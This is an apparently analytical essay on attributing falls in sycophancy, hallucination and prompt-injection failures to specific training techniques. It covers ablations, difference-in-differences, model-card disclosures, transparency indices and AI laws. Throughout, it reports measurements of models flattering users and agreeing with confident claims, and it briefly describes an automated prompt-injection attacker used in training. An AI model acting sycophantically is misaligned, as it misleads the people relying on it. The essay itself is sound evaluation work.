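AI companies learn from one another quickly. They publish many of their methods, so competitors can start work on their own versions immediately. In the GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI referred readers to a paper explaining safe-completions. Researchers also change employers and take their know-how with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, joined Anthropic in 2024.

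Techniques can also spread through suppliers. Several leading companies have bought training examples and human ratings from the same contractors, such as Scale AI. If a contractor starts selling examples of models admitting that they don't know an answer, its customers may all improve at about the same time, leaving no company without the technique to compare them with.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the answers of its own R1 model to pass on R1's reasoning. Training on a cautious model's answers may make the new model more cautious too, even if its developer never decided to copy a technique for declining to answer.

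If company B copied company A's new technique, comparing the two usually underestimates the technique's effect. The comparison can overestimate the effect if A also copied something useful from B, because the calculation then credits that gain to A's new technique. An analyst can check for copying by seeing whether B's improvement began soon after the technique became public. Comparing A with several companies also helps, particularly if some had little access to the technique.

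Results from several companies can look much the same whether they copied one another or not. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Each question came in a neutral form and in a form ending with "right?", which invites agreement. These are the changes in how often models agreed when Parikh added "right?":

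| Model family | Early models | Latest models | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 points | −28 points | 32 points |
| Claude | +7 points | −32 points | 39 points |
| Qwen | +16 points | −11 points | 27 points |

Claude shifted by 39 points, but difference-in-differences with GPT as the comparison group gives an estimate of only 7. That estimate is right if something unrelated to safety techniques moved both families by 32 points. If both companies used similar techniques against sycophancy, the estimate misses most of their effect. Also, not all of the shift is an improvement. A model that ignored the user's wish for agreement would score zero, so at −32 the wording still changes the answer a great deal, now in the opposite direction.

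### Checking for parallel trends

Even without copying, the two companies may have been improving at different speeds. The usual check is to compare their earlier releases. Suppose that over the previous year A's rate fell from 24% to 20% and B's from 20% to 18%, so A was already improving by 2 points more than B. If that difference would have continued without the technique, the technique accounts for only 3 of the estimated 5 points. Similar earlier trends would make the estimate more credible, but the trends could still have diverged later for other reasons.

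When the companies start at different levels, the estimated effect depends on whether the drop is measured in points or percentages. B's rate fell from 18% to 13%, a drop of 5 points, or 28%. Without the technique, A's rate would have fallen from 20% to 15% if it had dropped by the same number of points, or to 14.4% if it had dropped by the same percentage. A's rate actually fell to 10%, so the estimated effect is 5 points by the first method and 4.4 by the second. The analyst should choose between points and percentages before seeing which gives the larger effect.

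Companies that adopted a technique early make poor comparisons for those that adopted it late. Suppose company C adopts a technique a year after company A and improves by 6 points, while A improves by another 4 points because its engineers are still refining the technique. Using A as the comparison gives an effect of 2 points for C, although the technique might have caused all 6. Companies that haven't yet adopted the technique are a better comparison, but there may be none left.

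The estimate is also sensitive to chance because it combines four measurements. If each release varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points and a 95% margin of error of about 8. The 5-point effect in the example could then be due to chance.

### Before and after within one company

The simplest comparison is between one company's models before and after it adopted a technique. This assumes that, without the technique, measured safety would have stayed the same or continued its earlier trend. The main check is whether several earlier releases show a steady trend that breaks when the technique is introduced. Even a clear break rarely identifies the cause, because most releases contain many changes.

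OpenAI's results for GPT-5 are stronger evidence than most because they include a comparison on real users. On a fixed set of messages, gpt-5-main, which OpenAI had trained with the sycophancy reward described earlier, scored 0.052 for sycophancy, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, which assign users at random to different models, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

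Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, so differences in who used each model or what they asked can't explain these results. But OpenAI compared whole models, and gpt-5-main differs from GPT-4o in much more than the sycophancy reward. To isolate the reward's effect, OpenAI would have had to randomly assign users to two versions of gpt-5-main, one trained with the reward and one without.

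Outside testing suggests that the improvement is real. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the models in the ChatGPT interface, with research assistants as graders, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, so comparing an old model tested through the API with a new one tested in the app would have exaggerated the improvement.

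Google's Gemini models show the danger of looking at only two releases. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight models from three generations on 350 prompts that invite flattery or agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without any added instructions, the averages were:

| Generation | Average sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.64 |
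| Gemini 3.0 | 2.01 |

Sycophancy rose after Gemini 2.0, then fell roughly back to that level in Gemini 3.0. Someone who saw only the last two generations would miss the earlier rise and might credit a new technique in Gemini 3.0 with a large improvement. Capability rose throughout, so it can't by itself explain both the rise and the fall.

Keough suggests that Google may have moved towards training methods like DPO between the last two generations, but could not confirm this. The guess is weak because DPO made Zephyr more sycophantic than Mistral. The cause also need not have been a major change in training. Adding a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average score across all the models by 1.05 points, more than the 0.74-point rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5.

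Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was both the grader and one of the models tested, which could have favoured the newest generation. But in a sample covering all three generations, Keough found that it graded more harshly than DeepSeek V3 did by a similar amount for each generation (0.50 to 0.56 points), so grader bias probably doesn't explain the reversal.

A safety measure can also change when the company is working on something else. OpenAI's October 2025 update aimed to improve responses to users in distress, but on SimpleQA the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52% and the share of right answers fell from 46% to 44%. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 3-point rise, although OpenAI rounded the figures and another training run might have given a different result.

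In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o got 44% right and 52% wrong, and gpt-5-main got 46% right and 47% wrong. Two months after launch, the default GPT-5 model had lost that gain and was back at GPT-4o's level on both measures. Anyone who credits a hallucination technique with a change of 3 to 5 points on this test should first explain why the change is more than ordinary variation between updates.

### How few comparisons there are

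In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) planned to compare eight newer models with older ones from the same families. Their 3,000 questions covered things a model should not know or probably would not know, such as invented people, events after its training cutoff and very obscure facts. The overall score, from 0 to 1, rewards withholding an answer or hedging, avoiding unqualified false answers, and stating confidence that matches accuracy.

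Only four pairs were usable. The older DeepSeek model was no longer available, two newer Gemini models could not run with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 did not return answers reliably. In all four remaining pairs, the newer model scored higher, by 0.052 on average.

Four pairs are too few for any result to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If newer models were no better in general, each pair would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that all four would point in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. With six pairs, that chance would have been 0.031, and with all eight planned pairs it would have been 0.008.

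The overall score also hides what happened to false answers. The paper's results for each model give these changes:

| Older and newer model | Rise in overall score | Unqualified false answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.093 | 65.3% to 63.1% |
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.067 | 55.9% to 48.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.026 | 11.2% to 11.1% |
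| Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.023 | 12.6% to 16.0% |

Claude 5 Sonnet gave more false answers than its predecessor. It still scored higher overall because its stated confidence matched its accuracy much better. A claim that hallucination fell in all four families would therefore be wrong, even though all four scores improved.

More comparisons become impossible each year as companies withdraw old models. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The last fixed version OpenAI offered dated from November 2024, months before the update that made the model sycophantic. Outsiders therefore can't measure how sycophantic the updated model was or test new explanations for its behavior.

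Even where old models remain available, their release dates don't reliably show when a company adopted a technique. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it, or add a technique later without changing the model's name. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size and training recipe, as Parikh notes. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) used a regression on the safety violations of open models to try to separate the effects of size and release date. Larger models and newer models both had fewer violations, and the two effects were similar in magnitude. But the effect of release date includes everything that changed over time, so it can't be attributed to safety training. The study also covered only four model families, too few to judge how much each developer's own methods mattered.

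### Evidence for and against a causal claim

A lower failure rate does little to support a claim about a technique if other causes would have produced the same fall. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the technique was the cause ÷ chance of it if something else was)

Suppose a reader thinks abstention training and a larger model are equally likely to be the main cause of a fall in hallucination. The reader then sees that right answers stayed level while abstentions rose, which might have a probability of 70% under the first explanation and 10% under the second. The odds become 7 to 1 in favour of abstention training. If the reader then learns that abstentions had already been rising for two releases before the company introduced the training, which might have a probability of 10% under the first explanation and 50% under the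 second, the odds drop to 1.4 to 1. The probabilities are guesses, but writing them down forces the reader to consider what they would expect to see under each explanation.

Timing is the easiest prediction to check. In Parikh's tests, resistance to "right?" grew over successive generations in several families, so no technique introduced in 2026 can explain the whole shift. A sharp change at a known date, like the one in GPT-4o, is better evidence than a gradual one.

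Applying a technique more strongly should usually have a larger effect. In the abstention experiments described earlier, errors fell each time the researchers raised the reward for abstaining. Outsiders can sometimes look for the same relationship when a company applies a technique to only some of its models or languages. But a more elaborate technique isn't always a stronger one. Keough's short instruction lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, while a longer procedure that made the model check its reasoning lowered it only to 1.42.

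The pattern across tests is often more informative than the size of any one improvement. OpenAI's October update should have helped most with users in distress, and it did:

| Safe responses | 15 August version | 3 October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | +65.3 points |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | +46.9 points |
| Eleven other kinds of disallowed content | 65.3% to 93.3% | 70.6% to 95.9% | +5.3 points (median) |
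| Four jailbreak tests | 92.6% to 96.7% | 95.7% to 98.1% | +1.4 to +3.1 points |
| Six tests with images | 98.2% to 100% | 98.6% to 99.6% | −0.5 to +0.8 points |

Part of the gain in the first two rows probably comes from OpenAI basing the tests on cases that its existing models handled badly. But it built the other eleven tests the same way, and their gains were much smaller, so the results still support the claim that the update helped with distress. Ten of those eleven scores also rose, which suggests that the training had wider benefits or that the update included other improvements.

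Tests that the technique should not affect are useful controls if their scores have room to change. The image test scores in OpenAI's addendum hardly changed, but the older model already gave safe responses at least 98% of the time, so even a broad improvement would barely have shown. SimpleQA is a better control because its score could easily have moved in either direction. The score got worse, so the update did not make the model better at everything.

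Parikh's study includes a similar check on resistance to sycophancy. A softer ending such as "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45 models, by an average of 19.6 points over the neutral question. Part of that rise may be reasonable, since "maybe?" also makes the claim more modest. But the ending should have made little difference if newer models had learned to ignore users' preferences in general. The result is more consistent with training that taught them to resist confident requests for agreement.

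The jailbreak tests in GPT-5's system card are a useful control for judging the effect of its sycophancy reward. On all four tests, gpt-5-main scored within 1 point of GPT-4o, while its sycophancy score was almost two-thirds lower. A general improvement in safety training would probably have raised the jailbreak scores too, so the cause seems specific to sycophancy. The reward is a good candidate, but OpenAI could have produced the same pattern by giving less weight to users' thumbs-up ratings.

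## What companies disclose and what outsiders would need

Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI gave less weight to users' thumbs-up ratings when it trained GPT-5. Many comparisons between releases are inconclusive because outsiders lack facts like this, which the developer has. Companies publish some of these facts in their system cards (Google calls them model cards) and give others to regulators in confidence.

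### What the cards reveal about training

OpenAI's training section for GPT-6 Astra is three short paragraphs long. OpenAI describes the data only as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information, and says that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before it answers. The section has no figures for data or computation and doesn't name a base model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published eight weeks earlier, is slightly more detailed. It lists the data sources as the public internet, outside partners, users, and human trainers and researchers, and mentions classifiers that help keep harmful material out of the training data.

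OpenAI may well have used the same sources and classifiers for Astra, but readers can't tell from the later section. This matters because OpenAI credits part of Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pre-training data, and the training section doesn't describe what changed.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It describes their training data as a proprietary mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. But Anthropic does disclose that the two models have identical weights (the parameters learned in training). Mythos 5 is for vetted partners, and Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

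Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so differences between them can't come from scale or training data. Fable 5 scores about the same as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger, and about the same as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is in effect an ablation of the safeguards, which readers can recognise only because Anthropic disclosed the shared weights.

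Google discloses which earlier model some of its models are based on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) states under "model dependencies" that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The two models would suit the shared-base comparison described earlier if Google only redid the post-training, but "based on" could also cover further pre-training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 for some subjects and January 2025 for others. Google evidently added newer data on some subjects, so a comparison with earlier models doesn't hold the data constant.

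Google described its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) as more informative than earlier cards, including about training data. Training still takes up little space in Google's longest documents. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9, while the alignment assessment starts on page 90.

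Some of the most useful details concern whether a company fixed a problem through training or through a system prompt. Anthropic found that its June model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and planned to address the problem in training for later models. If the next model handles these conversations well without the prompt, a tester using the API, which lacks that prompt, would see a large improvement, while people using claude.ai might notice none.

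OpenAI had relied on cautious prompts to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. If GPT-5.5 was tested with the prompts, the new training may have worked well, since it nearly matched the prompts it replaced.

Dates are harder to find. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives each card one date, which can be when it was published or last updated. The cards for Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, two generations of Google's open models, have the same date. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also describes a significant delay in releasing the card for Gemini 2.5, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

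### How the companies score on transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering one kind of disclosure, such as the amount of computation in the final training run. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. On average, the companies met 41 indicators.

The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, but the Index is still the widest comparison available. These are some of the scores:

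| Share of indicators met | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 100% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| Computation and energy | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Capabilities and their evaluation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 40% |
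| Risks and their evaluation | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| Safety mitigations | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 37% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far more about their safety measures than about their models' training data and computation, which are the main confounders. Readers therefore learn mostly about the techniques a company wants credit for.

IBM is the exception, as it met every indicator on training, including releasing code that others can use to train and run the model. Openly available weights don't guarantee this level of disclosure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of its national model, so others could repeat the training with one part changed.

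No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests, and none published the code and prompts needed to reproduce its tests of safety mitigations. Both indicators matter for causal claims, and even IBM missed them, though it met the other 28 indicators in this part of the Index.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is a poor measure of the trend. Wan and colleagues made the Index stricter, kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and added companies that tend to disclose little. Individual disclosures that stopped are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 Index also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

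### Why scores from different cards don't make a trend

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and tests change. Comparisons between Astra and the older models in the card's own tables are more reliable, but the older models' scores may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI first released.

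A card can also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. It also updated some alignment tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix. Anyone quoting a score therefore needs the card's date as well as its title.

When a company changes its methods, even the company itself can be unable to check its earlier figures. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in real use, but by the time it wrote the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its forecasting method too much to compare the forecast fairly with what happened.

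### Disclosures that would test each explanation

Each disclosure in this table would let outsiders test a specific rival explanation for a fall in hallucinations or another failure rate. The last column marks the smallest set of disclosures that could settle a claim about one technique in one release.

| Disclosure | Rival explanation it tests | In the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models rerun on one frozen, held-out test | The questions, grader or settings changed | Yes |
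| Results with browsing off and on | Web search removed the errors | |
| Whether two releases share a base model | A better base model removed them | |
| Training computation, at least in narrow bands | Scale removed them | |
| Which techniques entered which release, when and in what amount | The fall began earlier, or the old model already had the technique | Yes |
| Ablations with several runs, null results included | Another change in the release, or chance, caused the fall | Yes |
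| Contamination checks | The model had seen the questions | |
| Answers to individual questions | The model became more cautious or wrote answers of a different length | |
| Access to intermediate checkpoints | An earlier stage of training caused the fall | |

For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tried a version of the frozen test on real conversations. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. It had GPT-5.5 do the same so that any fault in the method would affect both models. On average, Sol produced about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

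Because both models answered the same conversations, a change in what users asked can't explain those differences, but chance might. OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten independent categories and no real change in any, the chance of at least one "significant" result could be as high as 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Outsiders can run a frozen test themselves only while the old model is available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users choose an exact version, keep old versions accessible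 for a reasonable period and assure users that they are doing so. They know of no provider that does all of this.

Fixed versions would not be enough to explain an improvement, because a commercial system may also include hidden prompts, filters and search. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders can't separate the model's contribution from that of these other parts. They propose that companies offer the model on its own, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or let researchers control the other parts. The browsing comparison in the table is one case of this.

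Answers to individual questions would let readers check explanations that the company hasn't considered. The value of such detail is clear from HealthBench, a test of health conversations for which OpenAI publishes the average answer length as well as the score. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2, slightly above GPT-5's 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters compared with 2,904. To stop longer answers from gaining an advantage, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000:

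GPT-5.1: 64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 50.9

GPT-5: 63.1 − 2.99 × (2,904 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 57.7

This adjustment turns a 1-point gain into a 7-point loss. Readers could test other adjustments if they had the full answers. Publishing the answers could leak the test to later models, so a company might give them to reviewers first and release them publicly when it retires the test.

Training computation would have to be reported in narrow bands. In the invented regression used earlier, every tenfold increase in computation lowered the hallucination rate by 6 points. If two models are in the same hundredfold band, the difference in their computation could explain anywhere from 0 to 12 points of the drop in hallucination rate between them. With a threefold band, it could explain at most about 3 points.

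Outsiders also need to know how much of each technique a company applied to each release. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI writes that Astra continues to "scale" this approach, so earlier models evidently had some of the training. If a list of techniques left out the amounts, readers would see GPT-Red under both Astra and an earlier model and could wrongly conclude that it can't explain the difference between them.

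Astra resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red as the attacker in this test, so some of the gain may be specific to that attacker. An ablation would not reveal this unless the test included other attackers, which is why the frozen test in the table has to be held out from training.

### The smallest set for one technique

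A good ablation, which compares versions of a model with and without the technique, makes several of the other disclosures unnecessary. If both versions have the same base model and browsing settings, those factors can't explain the difference in their results. Most contamination also affects both versions, unless the technique's own training examples resemble the test. The company still has to report the total fall between releases on the same test and disclose how much the old release already used the technique.

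Suppose the hallucination rate per question falls from 20% to 12% between two releases, and replacing the new technique with the old release's version raises it to 15%. The technique then accounts for 3 of the 8 points, or 38%. If repeated training runs vary by 2 points, as in the earlier example, the range depends heavily on the number of runs:

| Invented example: runs of each version | Effect of the technique | Share of the 8-point fall |
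|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 ± 2.8 points | 3% to 73% |
| 16 | 3 ± 1.4 points | 20% to 55% |

Four runs are enough to suggest that the technique helps but not to show whether it was the main cause. A company that can afford only a few runs could claim that the technique helps without claiming that it caused most of the improvement.

An industry-wide claim would require every major company to report when it adopted the technique and in which models. The other disclosures in the table are most useful where nobody has published an ablation, because they help outsiders rule out confounders one at a time.

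### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on documenting how companies train models. Since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models to record their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, the data and computation used, and evaluation results. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, includes a standard form for recording much of this.

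The public has no right to see the completed form. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the information, and businesses that build products on the model receive part of it. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing more. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

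Regulators could learn a model's training computation and parent model, which would help them judge whether scale, rather than a safety technique, explains an improvement. But a provider can comply by recording what it did and why, without showing that any design choice worked as intended.

The Act also requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but they can give sizes in broad bands. In the summary for its Gemini 3 Pro models, Google (2026) had three options for the amount of video: less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, or more than 1 million hours. A company could multiply its video data by nearly 100 and stay in the middle band, so the summary is of little use for tracking changes between releases.

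California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of these risks and the role of outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions. The assessments may cover resistance to jailbreaks, but they generally don't cover everyday hallucinations.

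SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, which is the closest the law comes to regulating causal claims. A company might break this rule if it credited jailbreak training with reducing such a risk after its own ablation had shown no effect. An untested claim would be harder to challenge, because the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

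New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is similar, but it adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) says it is the first state law to require such audits of large frontier developers.

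None of these laws requires a company to run an ablation or to show that a technique caused an improvement. The Illinois audits might eventually cover such evidence if a company's safety framework depends on a technique working.

### Objections to disclosure, and possible answers

Competition is an obvious reason for companies to be secretive. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see computation as a core advantage over their rivals, and Michaelov and colleagues also attribute the growing scarcity of information to competition.

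A company can protect its advantage by publishing the size of an effect without explaining how it was achieved. It could report that a technique cut wrong answers by a third and right answers by 2% without revealing the reward or the training data. OpenAI did something close to this with safe-completions, describing the models in its controlled comparison only as having a setup like o4-mini's.

Companies could also delay publication, since competitors often copy successful techniques within a year or so. Companies sometimes publish old internal measurements, as OpenAI did when it released pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. But a company that waits may retire the models that outsiders need to check its results. It could instead deposit the results and the model's saved answers with a trusted outside body at launch and publish them later.

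Lawsuits also discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright cases give companies a reason to hide their training data, and that reporting risks could expose them to claims from people their models have harmed. A company can publish an ablation without listing its data sources, so copyright is hardly an obstacle there. Liability is a more serious one. If a company's own experiment showed that a technique prevented dangerous answers and the company left it out to save money, the result could become evidence against it.

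Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding some information, according to Wan and colleagues. Security is a strong reason to withhold intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them because the model can carry out cyberattacks. A detailed ablation of jailbreak training could also show attackers which methods still work. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold information about hallucinations, since knowing how often a model abstains on trivia questions would do little to help an attacker.

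Wan and colleagues reply that companies can often disclose something useful at little risk. Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, even though this information is security-sensitive. A company could also publish the average effect of its training on jailbreaks and share the results for each type of attack only with reviewers.

One company cited workload as its reason for declining to take part in the Index, and another argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses. That argument is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers all focus on business customers. The workload objection is stronger for ablations, which use computing power as well as staff time.

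IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run, $2 million for searching for good training settings, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Since experiments were already a substantial part of the budget, publishing those a company has already run should cost little by comparison. Running new ablations would cost more. If one round of post-training cost $200,000, six more would add 12% to the total.

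Companies could also worry that readers will misinterpret small experiments, since an effect measured in a small model may not hold in a large one. OpenAI was still changing the jailbreak test in its GPT-5.6 card, but it published the results, including declines from earlier models, and described them as "directional rather than definitive". A company could publish a small ablation with a similar caveat, ideally after running it at several model sizes.

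Selective reporting can be just as misleading. If a company tests 20 useless techniques, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). Readers who see only that result will take it as good evidence. Preregistration makes selective reporting harder to hide, because the company would deposit its list of techniques, tests and planned number of runs before seeing any results, then report every outcome.

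Confidential review could combine these safeguards. An auditor or a government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would hold the frozen test and the preregistered plan. The company would train the versions and return their answers, which the reviewer would grade without knowing which version had the technique. The reviewer could then publish the effect and its margin of error without revealing the training recipe.

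Outside testing is already common enough to make this practical. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, to measure Astra's resistance to prompt injection, and five of the 13 companies in the Index named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. But those evaluators mostly need access only to a finished model. To confirm that two versions differ only in the technique being tested, a reviewer would also have to inspect the training data, settings and logs, which companies guard much more closely.
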